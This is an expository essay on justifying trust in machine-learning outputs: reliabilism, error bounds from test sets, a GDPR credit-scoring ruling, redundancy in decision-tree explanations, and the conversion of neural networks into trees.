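Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, as summarised in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, the justification does not have to come from inside the process, so people were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone understood how eyes work.

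Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called it computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends it to machine learning, so that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. For both philosophers, evidence of reliability includes checks of the program against its specification and against observations, tests of whether its results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. This justification is defeasible, meaning new evidence can overturn it.

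Doctors have often used treatments that no one could explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. Some authors go further and call the preference for interpretable medical systems a "lethal prejudice", because such systems may be less accurate. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject this charge, arguing that patients benefit only if they and their doctors interpret the outputs well, so a less accurate system that people understand could do more good.

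A test record can support a precise claim about reliability. Suppose the lender tests a network on 300 past loans not used in its training, and the network predicts every outcome correctly. If its true error rate is p, the probability of getting 300 independent cases right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049 when p is 1%. A network that was wrong 1% of the time or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

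When there are no errors, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular network has an error rate below 1%, which would also depend on how good such networks usually are.

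The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 loans were really 100 loans that each appeared three times, the bound would be about 3%. The lender also can't use the same test both to choose a network and to certify it. Out of 100 networks with a true error rate of 1%, about five would get a perfect score by luck, and the lender might pick one of those.

The reliabilist can now give the sceptic a stated reason and a step to check. The network made no errors in 300 cases drawn at random from the population it will be used on, and the 1% bound on its error rate follows from that by arithmetic. This argument justifies some confidence in the next output without referring to the network's weights. It is not a deduction that the applicant will repay, because its conclusion is about an error rate. To apply that rate to this applicant, the lender has to assume that nothing known about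 the applicant makes an error more likely.

### When the population changes

The bound applies only if new cases come from the same population as the tested ones. Suppose the lending network is right about everyone except low-income applicants whose guarantor is secretly insolvent. It approves all of these applicants, and they all default. If they make up one in 200 applicants, the error rate is 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that a test of 300 cases will include none of them. Then a recession bankrupts many guarantors, and the group grows to one in five applicants. The error rate is now 20%, although the network's weights are the same and the lender ran the test honestly.

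Lenders face this problem even without a recession. They find out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A test set of past loans therefore leaves out rejected applicants, and some of the new applicants will resemble them.

Duede gives further reasons why good test results alone cannot justify trust in a network. Training can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. For example, suppose all past applicants with a guarantor applied at one branch, and nobody else applied there. One network might learn to look for a guarantor and another to look for that branch. They would get the same score on past loans but disagree about a new applicant at that branch who had no guarantor. Duede also points out that extreme events are much more common in some fields than they would be under a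 bell curve. In those fields, even a large test set will miss many of the unusual cases the model will eventually face.

A reliabilist might answer that astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone understood the optics, and that alchemists used litmus without a theory of acidity. Duede replies that a physical process connects these instruments to what they measure, but no comparable process connects a network's output to the world. Mercury, for example, expands at the same rate whenever it gets warmer, so scientists can find out by experiment where a thermometer works and rely on it within those limits.

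Duede also rejects the comparison with human experts. A physicist can take a mathematician's word for a theorem, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them in this way. He still thinks that scientists can be justified in trusting networks, but that philosophers need a new account of why.

The contrast with thermometers is convincing for lending, because whether a guarantor makes repayment more likely depends on laws, wages and the economy, which are much less stable than the properties of mercury. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* likewise treats a medical model's opacity as a problem insofar as it could undermine the model's ability to generalise to new cases or the decisions clinicians make with it.

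The sceptic can use this to make a better argument. Someone who knows that a network relies on guarantors can ask, when a recession begins, whether guarantors are still solvent. Someone who knows only the test score may have to wait years for borrowers to default. The lender could retest the network regularly and watch for changes in the applications, but it would miss changes that the applications don't record, such as a guarantor becoming insolvent.

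This is a good reason to want to know what a network relies on, but it doesn't show that the network's conclusions are illegitimate. As long as the population stays the same, a good test record is evidence that they are usually correct. A lender who knew what the network relies on would know what to investigate, but still wouldn't know whether a guarantor was insolvent.

### What an affected person is owed

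A scientist or a bank handles many cases, so either can plan for a 1% error rate and tolerate a few mistakes. A loan applicant has only one case, and the error rate doesn't tell her whether the network was wrong about her. Even if the lender has good grounds to believe she will default, she may want to know what counted against her so she can dispute it or do something about it.

Zednik uses a loan-assessment system to show how these needs differ. The bank teller has to know what to enter, and the employee who decides has to know that a risk score of 0.794 is high. A regulator has to find out whether the system treats a foreign place of birth as a risk, and an engineer has to know which internal variables to change. The applicant needs to know which facts about her led to the decision. Zednik therefore suggests that making the system transparent to her means "looking out" at the facts its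 data represent, instead of inside the system.

European law gives the applicant a right to some of this information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what companies have to provide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

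The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency argued that this logic was a trade secret. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

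An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had violated the GDPR, but it remained unclear what the agency had to disclose. A second court, in Vienna, appointed an expert, who recommended giving CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which that value would stay the same. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

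The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because it is meant to help people challenge a decision. A company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail. The Court added that complex calculations do not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

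A printout of a network's trace would therefore fail as an explanation for an applicant, even though it proves what the output is. The same would be true of a decision tree whose path to its conclusion had thousands of tests. The ruling does not forbid a company from disclosing a formula, but the formula alone is not enough.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In the lending example, the lender could tell a refused applicant with a low income and no guarantor that it would have approved her with a guarantor or with an income above the threshold. Both statements follow from the model, and an engineer could check similar statements about a large network by running it again with different inputs. Such statements would help the applicant decide what to do next, but they don't show that the refusal was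 justified, because they would be just as true if the lender had trained the network on forged records.

The applicant can also ask to see the data the lender holds about her and check whether they are correct. The Court found this right in a different part of the same GDPR article. If the lender recorded her income incorrectly, the derivation of the refusal is valid but one of its premises is false, and she can point this out without understanding the network.

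The judgment requires the explanation to let people understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used that data. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. A judge or regulator could thus compare the full formula with the explanation that CK received. The judgment does not address whether the agency's scores accurately predicted who would pay their phone bills.

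## What following a decision tree step by step establishes

A decision tree appears to give an applicant what a printout of a network's arithmetic cannot: a few tests, in words she already knows, that end in the decision. Here is the lending tree's path for someone with a low income and a guarantor, written as an argument:

- If x1 = 0, the tree tests x2.
- For this applicant, x1 = 0.
- Therefore the tree tests x2.
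- If the tree tests x2 and x2 = 1, it approves.
- For this applicant, x2 = 1.
- Therefore the tree approves.

Both steps have the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", which logicians call modus ponens. If the premises are true, the tree's output must be "approve", and anyone with the tree and the application form can check this in seconds.

The argument also covers other applicants. If the first test is whether income is below $30,000, the same path applies to everyone below that line who has a guarantor, whatever their exact income, age or address. This is an advantage over a network's trace, which covers only one exact set of inputs. But the argument establishes only what the model does, and the lender still has to rely on past loans to predict whether the applicant will repay.

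### How much a leaf's records support

Suppose 18 of the 20 past applicants who reached a leaf repaid. Twenty loans are too few to establish that 90% of all such applicants repay. A group of 20 would contain 18 or more repayments about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 68%, and 18 or fewer about as rarely if the true rate were 99%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%. With 1,800 repayments in 2,000 loans, it would run only from about 89% to 91%. The lending tree's leaf for low-income applicants with a guarantor has only two loans, both repaid, so its interval runs from about 16% to 100%.

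Small leaves are common in practice because every split divides the records further. In experiments that Izza and colleagues ran in 2020, one program built a tree with 254 leaves from a lending dataset of 5,082 records, an average of at most 20 records per leaf.

The interval also overstates the tree's reliability. It assumes that the lender chose the group before looking at the outcomes, whereas a tree-learning program searches for groups whose outcomes agree. Suppose only half of all borrowers repay and the program examines 40 separate groups of five. All five members of a given group repay with probability 1 in 32, so the chance of at least one such group among the 40 is about 72%. The program would probably make that group a leaf with a perfect repayment record. The lender can correct for this by recounting the outcomes at each leaf using loans withheld from the program, although this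 leaves fewer records for building the tree.

A reader can follow the path correctly and learn none of this, because the path looks the same whether the leaf is based on two loans or two thousand. Some programs print the counts next to each leaf, which helps, but the counts support an induction and add nothing to the deduction.

### Tests that make no difference

Another flaw in the path for the low-income applicant with a guarantor is that it includes x1 = 0, although x2 = 1 alone guarantees approval. An applicant who hears "we approved you because you have a low income and a guarantor" might conclude that her low income helped.

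Izza and colleagues compare each path with a sufficient explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the output however the other features vary, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. For this applicant, the only such set is x2 = 1. They call a path redundant if it includes a test that can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

Testing for a guarantor first would shorten this applicant's path, but an applicant with a high income and no guarantor would then go through two tests, even though her high income alone is enough for approval. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that no ordering avoids the problem. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets at least one of m conditions. Whichever condition the tree tests first, an applicant who meets it is approved at once. For everyone else, the same rule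 remains with m − 1 conditions. This repeats until one condition is left, so an applicant who meets only that condition goes through m tests, although the last one alone is enough for approval. With ten conditions, nine of the ten tests on that path are unnecessary, even in the smallest tree that computes the rule correctly.

A program can remove the unnecessary tests afterwards. Suppose the lender approves people who have either a high income and a steady job, or a guarantor and collateral. A tree for this rule tests income first, then the job if income is high, and tests the guarantor and collateral when the first pair fails. An applicant with a high income, no steady job, a guarantor and collateral passes through all four tests. Izza and colleagues' method works backwards from the leaf. At each test it asks whether a refusal would become possible if that feature could take any value:

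- Without collateral, the tree would refuse her, so collateral stays.
- Without a guarantor, it would also refuse her, so the guarantor stays.
- With a steady job, it would still approve her, so the test on the job goes.
- With a low income, the tree would go straight to the guarantor and collateral and approve her, so the test on income goes too.

The guarantor and the collateral remain. Removing the unneeded features takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, so it is fast even for large trees. For one of the two programs in the 2020 experiments, cleaning up a tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds for training it. The method guarantees that no other feature can be removed, but it does not always find the smallest set of features, which is a much harder problem.

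Those experiments used two tree-learning programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) looks for accurate trees with at most six tests per path, while the older ITI builds deeper ones. On average, 32.1% of paths in the IAI trees were redundant and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees. The share varied a great deal between datasets, as these four from Izza and colleagues show:

| Data | Paths, IAI | Redundant, IAI | Paths, ITI | Redundant, ITI |
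|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
| Chess endgames | 25 | 80% | 34 | 79% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |
| Capital letters | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

The digit and letter trees sort their inputs into 10 and 26 classes. With so many classes, dropping a test from a path usually lets some inputs reach a leaf with a different class, which probably explains why so few of these trees' paths are redundant. A tree that makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, has many more chances to test something that doesn't affect the result.

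In 2022 the same researchers checked 24 trees that textbooks, surveys and research papers had printed as examples, and every tree had at least one path with an unnecessary test. One was the first tree in a 1984 book on decision trees by Leo Breiman and three colleagues. Breiman later gave trees an A+ for interpretability, but two of the four paths in this one contain an unnecessary test. The researchers also examined trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the best tree with few leaves. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in those trees had unnecessary tests, and on one path two of the five tests were enough.

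The largest gaps appeared in very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 tests, although five or six features would have guaranteed its output. Part of that gap may come from repeated tests of the same feature, which are common in ITI's trees.

In these percentages, a path counts as redundant if even one test on it is unnecessary, and in many of the redundant paths most of the tests were needed. The method also assumes that features can vary independently. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. Suppose a form records whether the applicant names a guarantor and whether that guarantor has signed, and the lender requires both. The standard method reports both facts as necessary because it includes the case where a guarantor has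 signed but was not named. That case cannot occur, so the signature alone is enough.

Like the hex on the salt, an unnecessary test leaves the argument valid but can mislead about why its conclusion holds. Both accounts of the approval are true, but "low income, then guarantor" lists the tests the program ran, while "guarantor" identifies the fact about the applicant that secured the approval. She would want to know that fact, and reading the path does not show her which one it was.

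### One rule written as many trees

Even the record of which tests ran, and in what order, can depend on the outcome of a single loan in the training data. In the eight loans that produced the lending tree, all four high-income borrowers repaid. Suppose one of the three without a guarantor had defaulted instead. The average Gini impurity for a first split on income would rise from 0.25 to about 0.44, while the figure for guarantors would stay at 0.30, so the program would test for a guarantor first. It would then split the applicants without a guarantor by income and approve those with a high income, because two of the three such borrowers in the training data repaid.

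The new tree gives the same output as the old one for all four possible applicants, but the low-income applicant with a guarantor now follows a path with only one test, which does not check her income. Changing a single record has changed the explanation of her approval without changing any decision. With more features, such a change can also alter the decisions.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how often different trees compute the same function. For several datasets, they collected all the small trees that scored almost as well as the best one. They found about 12,800 such trees on average for data on whether people released from prison were arrested again within two years. Removing trivial duplicates left about 3,900, which computed about 2,100 different functions. They write that when a rule requires two conditions,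 "either order is equally justified" for testing them, although a practitioner would normally use only one of the trees.

The order also matters when information is missing. Suppose an applicant with a guarantor leaves the income field blank. The tree that tests income first cannot proceed, although the guarantor is enough for approval. McTavish and colleagues solve this by rewriting the tree as a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for the conclusion. The lending tree becomes "approve if x1 = 1 or x2 = 1", and the two conditions can be checked in either order. No condition on such a list contains unnecessary tests, so the rewrite also removes the redundancy that Izza and colleagues found.

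The rewrite relies on a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that for some trees its running time and memory grow exponentially with the size of the tree. It can also wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ, unless the software always breaks ties between equally short formulas the same way. They show that other methods can do the same jobs in polynomial time. Comparing two trees is manageable because it only requires checking each pair of paths, one from each tree. The trees are equivalent unless some applicant could follow both paths in a pair and get different outputs. The two lending trees have three paths each, so there are nine pairs to check.

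The length of a path is also a poor guide to how easily a decision could be reversed. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) instead uses the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the output. In the original lending tree, an applicant with a high income and a guarantor is approved after one test, but she would have to lose both before the tree refused her. The applicant with only a guarantor is approved after two tests and would be refused if she lost the guarantor.

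### When the tests can be read but the tree cannot

The trees so far have been small enough to draw. If every path in a tree has 20 tests, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. An applicant could still check her own path within a few minutes. A regulator who wants to know what kind of people the tree refuses has to consider every leaf, which would take 12 days without a break at one leaf per second. Few datasets would support such a tree, which needs over a million records to have even one per leaf, but real trees can still be far too large to read. ITI's tree for capital letters had 2,429 leaves, and its longest path had 46 tests.

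Most tree-based models that do well on tables of data combine many trees. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random samples of the records and takes a majority vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors that remain, and adds up their outputs. Suppose 260 of a forest's 500 trees vote to approve an applicant. A derivation of this result has to include enough paths to establish a majority, which at ten tests per path means thousands of tests. No single path entails the approval, because the other trees could outvote it. The forest's output can be deduced just as a single tree's can, but the derivation is about as useful to a reader as a network's trace. Izza and colleagues' fast method for removing unnecessary tests does not carry over to forests, since finding a sufficient explanation for a forest is computationally hard.

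A small tree can also be unreadable if its features mean nothing to the reader. A tree that classifies photographs might test whether the pixel in row 112, column 87 is brighter than 0.43. Anyone can check this, but the result gives no reason to call the picture a horse. If the photographer had moved the camera slightly, the same pixel would show a different part of the animal. The lending tree avoids this problem because the lender chose meaningful inputs, and a network that receives only x1 and x2 uses those same inputs.

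Familiar features can mislead too. Suppose a tree refuses everyone from district A and approves everyone from district B, and the two districts send equal numbers of applicants. If 80% of the applicants from A and 20% of those from B belong to an ethnic minority, the tree refuses 80% of minority applicants and 20% of the others, even though none of its paths tests ethnicity. A regulator can see that the tree uses the district, which is a good reason to investigate, but needs population data to discover the effect. With a forest or a network, the regulator would first have to find out that the district mattered.

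### Whether people use readable models better

Supporters of readable models usually expect that people who can see how a model works will know when to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models made the same predictions, but some participants saw the formula and others saw only the output. The number of features also varied.

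In the experiment, people who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output. An applicant gains the same ability by reading a path through a decision tree. But these participants did not follow the model's output more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspected that the additional information overloaded people.

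The experiment used weighted sums, so its results may not hold for decision trees. A path through a tree also shows less at once than a formula with all its weights. Even so, the experiment separates knowing what a model will output from recognising that the output is wrong. People discussing readable models often treat these as one skill, but the second depends on what the reader knows about apartments or borrowers.

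### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and one of McTavish's co-authors, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Her first argument is that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards could replace the model if the two matched in every case. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. A tree does not have this problem, because its path is the calculation that produced the output.

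Her second argument is about data-entry errors. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk that a person will offend again. Its developer keeps the formula secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. If a clerk enters one of them incorrectly, neither the prisoner nor the board can easily see whether the error changed the score, which they could check in a minute if the score came from a short list of rules.

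Rudin offers such a list, which a program learned from data on people arrested in Florida. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. Rudin concludes that when the data have meaningful features, there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability. One reason she gives is that if very many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

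Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, disputes this position, listing "intrinsic interpretability" as the first of three myths about explaining AI. He equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing unnecessary, a standard that tree paths often fail to meet. He makes the same objection to lists of rules. A rule on a list applies only if no earlier rule does, so the full reason for an output includes the fact that the earlier rules didn't apply. In Rudin's example, the list predicts no arrest only for people who reach the final "everyone else", which states no reason. To explain the prediction for one of them, someone has to work out which facts about that person rule out all three earlier conditions.

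The objection depends on how interpretability is defined, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview that repeats the criticism, acknowledges that the term has no commonly accepted rigorous definition. A path with one unnecessary test is still much easier to check than a million multiplications. Izza and colleagues come close to this view in their 2022 paper, where they suggest that trees can justifiably be called interpretable because a program can quickly compute a rigorous explanation for any output, even though the path itself may be a poor one. This grants most of what Rudin needs for her argument, provided that the lender runs the program and gives applicants its result instead of the raw path.

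A more serious limit is that Rudin's argument supports readability but has little bearing on justification. A young man can see from her rule list exactly why it predicts another arrest. The list doesn't establish whether judges should act on his age and sex, or whether the rule holds outside Florida. Because the list is readable, people can raise these questions immediately, but answering them takes evidence and moral argument from outside the model.

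### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's claim about accuracy is easiest to assess by separating single trees from ensembles such as forests and boosted trees. McTavish and colleagues report that well-optimised single trees can approach the performance of ensembles, which are often the most accurate models for tables of data. They also note that simple trees compete well with complicated ones when the outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded features often have different outcomes. Outcomes for loans and arrests are noisy in this way. On the lending dataset, IAI's tree with 23 leaves was right about 73% of the test cases, while ITI's harder-to-read tree with 254 leaves was right about 65%.

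The thousands of near-optimal trees that McTavish and colleagues counted don't show that a small tree can match a forest, because they are close only to the best small tree, which may itself be much less accurate than the best forest. Tic-tac-toe shows how large this loss can be. The task in a standard dataset is to decide whether the player using crosses has won, which happens exactly when crosses fill one of eight lines. The answers contain no noise, so perfect accuracy is possible, but trees are poorly suited to a rule that any of eight combinations can satisfy. In the 2022 tests by Izza and colleagues, an optimal sparse tree with eight leaves was right only 83% of the time. On the capital letters, small size also reduced accuracy. IAI's tree with 64 leaves reached 58%, compared with 68% for ITI's tree with 2,429 leaves.

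The models that rank highest for accuracy on tabular data are ones that nobody can read. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. Boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when they had more time to train and the researchers combined several of them. Networks already trained on many other tables did especially well on smaller datasets. A lender who replaces a network with boosted trees may therefore lose little accuracy, but also gains little readability. Only a single small tree would be readable, and the accuracy lost by using one varies from one dataset to the next.

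The lender can measure how much accuracy it loses with a single tree by testing the tree and an ensemble on the same unseen loans. If the ensemble's accuracy is one percentage point higher, it makes 100 more correct decisions for every 10,000 applicants. The lender has to weigh that gain against the mistakes that people would catch because they can read the tree, such as a wrongly recorded income. A test on past loans does not count those mistakes, and the apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that people would catch many.

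## Rewriting a neural network as a decision tree

A person may be able to follow a small decision tree but not a large neural network, so engineers have tried to turn networks into trees in two ways. One is to train a tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network, and this is usually below 100%. The other is to rearrange the network's own arithmetic into a tree that gives the same output as the network for every input.

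### Learning a tree from a network's outputs

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an early program for building surrogate trees. It works on any kind of model because it uses only the model's outputs. TREPAN learns from examples, as the lender's tree-learning program did, but the network supplies the outcomes:

1. TREPAN runs the network on the training records and replaces each recorded outcome with the network's output. If the network would refuse a borrower who in fact repaid, the record now says "refuse".
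2. It generates extra cases by drawing a value for each feature according to how common that value is in the data, and runs the network on these too. Ordinary programs run short of records deep in a tree. In Craven's classification experiments, TREPAN had at least 10,000 cases at each point before it chose a test.
3. It finds the test that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result might be "at least two of these three: high income, guarantor, steady job".
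4. To decide which leaf to split next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 30% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.03. One with 5% of the cases and 40% disagreement scores 0.02, so it has to wait.
5. It stops when each leaf almost certainly contains a single output, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven set at 31 tests.

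Craven tried this on six classification tasks and compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that learned trees from the original records without a network. For the telephone task, TREPAN imitated groups of 20 networks.

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
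| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, but Craven had deliberately picked tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees. TREPAN's trees were also small, with 9 to 26 tests on average. But the number of tests understates how much there is to read, because one test can list many conditions. The trees for promoters (the places on DNA where copying of a gene begins) had about 12 tests but 105 conditions.

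Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's first test brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and further tests barely raised it. Many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, and the tree often got their direction wrong. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but these mattered little to a trader. The tree matched the network better on large movements, so trading on its forecasts would have earned almost as much as trading on the network's.

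### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a different kind of tree. Each test computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible classes. They chose the size of the tree in advance and trained all its weights together, as they would train a network. They used a mixture of the true labels and the network's outputs as targets. For a badly written 3, a network might return 70% for "3" and 30% for "8", which provides more information for training than the label does.

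On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A soft tree trained only on the labels reached 94.45%, and one trained using the network's predictions reached 96.76%. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, the share of images on which the tree and the network agree, but the accuracies put bounds on it. The second tree and the network must disagree on at least 99.21 − 96.76 = 2.45% of the images, and both must be right on at least 96.76 + 99.21 − 100 = 95.97%. The second tree's fidelity was therefore between about 96% and 97.6%. On a dataset of capital letters, where a group of networks scored 95.9% and the tree 81.0%, fidelity was at most 85.1%.

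To explain a classification, Frosst and Hinton list the tests on the path to the leaf with the highest probability. They can display the weights of each test as a picture, which is much easier to understand than a list of weights. One test separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8.

However, the path alone does not entail the output. A reader would also have to show that no other leaf has a higher probability. Suppose the first test gives a 55% probability of going right, where a second test splits evenly, so each leaf on that side gets 27.5%. On the left, a test sends 90% of the remaining 45% to one leaf, giving it 40.5%. The tree uses this leaf, even though the first test favoured the right.

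### How much a surrogate can explain

Some later surrogates are too large to read in full. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees to imitate networks that control a group of agents. It reports about 1,800 tests per tree when paths can have up to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when they can have up to 20. Software can prove properties of such a tree, but they carry over to the network only where the tree and network agree.

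*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that takes over only part of a language model's work. The tree starts with short rules taken from the model's answers and adds a test when a new answer contradicts the rule that covers the case. If no trusted rule applies, the tree passes the case to the model. This limits the damage when the tree imitates the model poorly, but a rule can become trusted after the model has confirmed it in only two episodes.

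Average fidelity can also hide leaves where the tree often disagrees with the network. A tree with 96% fidelity may agree with the network only 60% of the time at one leaf, if few applicants reach it. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, therefore measures confidence in an applicant's explanation by the fidelity at her leaf.

A model with high fidelity to a network can still give wrong outputs. Craven's tree for heart disease agreed with the network on 96% of patients, but the network was right about only 84.5%. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple weighted sum closely matched a network's predictions of medical costs but was worse than the network at predicting the actual costs.

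*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts a decision tree's fidelity to a network on a finite set of cases with equality on every possible input. Fidelity on past cases supports only the inductive conclusion that the tree will probably match the network on the next one. If the tree equals the network on every input, anyone who follows a case's path through the tree to "approve" can deduce that the network approves it.

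### Why a ReLU network is already a tree

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) shows how to build a tree that gives exactly the same outputs as a network. The method is easiest to see with ReLU, the function in the lending network. A ReLU unit is active when it passes on a positive sum and inactive when it returns 0. Once we know which units are active, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0. The network then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

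The tree tests whether each unit in the first layer is active, one unit at a time, then does the same for the next layer. The sum in each later unit is also a weighted sum of the original inputs, with weights that depend on which earlier units are active. The full list of active and inactive units is the activation pattern. Each leaf corresponds to one pattern and holds the formula for inputs with that pattern.

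Suppose the lender now records both of its conditions by degree. The input x1 is an income score between 0 and 1, and x2 is the share of the loan that a guarantor covers. The lender approves an applicant only if the output reaches 1. As before, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the output is h1 − h2. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 always equals x1 + x2 and needs no test. Only the test for h2 remains, which is whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1:

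- If x1 + x2 > 1, the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1.
- Otherwise h2 is 0, and the output is x1 + x2.

An applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 has a sum of 1.3, so the output is 1 and the lender approves. An applicant with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 has a sum of 0.7, and the lender declines. This tree has two leaves and matches the network on every possible applicant.

Aytekin gives a similar example, a network with four hidden units that learned to approximate y = x². Its tree has 16 leaves, but most are unreachable. For instance, if x is below −1.16, testing whether it is below 0.32 is redundant. Removing such tests reduces the tree to five leaves, each with a simple formula. A reader can deduce two errors from these formulas that are not obvious from the weights. The network returns a negative number whenever x is between about −0.12 and 0.21, although no square is negative. It also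 gives about 32 for 10², because its formula above x = 1 is 3.47x − 2.83.

The conversion is exact only for activation functions made of straight pieces, like ReLU. Aytekin extends the argument to smooth functions by treating them as having infinitely many pieces, but concedes that the resulting infinite tree may not be useful. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) instead approximates a smooth function with straight pieces, so the tree is again an approximation of the network.

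### The costs of an exact tree

An exact tree is harder to read than an ordinary one because its tests combine features. For example, "Is x1 + x2 above 1?" tests income and the guarantor together rather than either one alone. With hundreds of inputs, each test uses a weighted sum of hundreds of terms.

A tree that tests one feature at a time cannot match even the lending network exactly, because the line x1 + x2 = 1 is diagonal and the tree can only approximate it with steps. Suppose all combinations of scores are equally common. If the tree divides x1 into ten equal ranges and uses the best threshold for x2 in each, it has 20 leaves and agrees with the network on 97.5% of applicants. Reaching 99.9% this way would require 500 leaves.

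*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) finds the same weakness in surrogates that imitate a network only near a single input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. Soft trees, which can have diagonal boundaries, did better.

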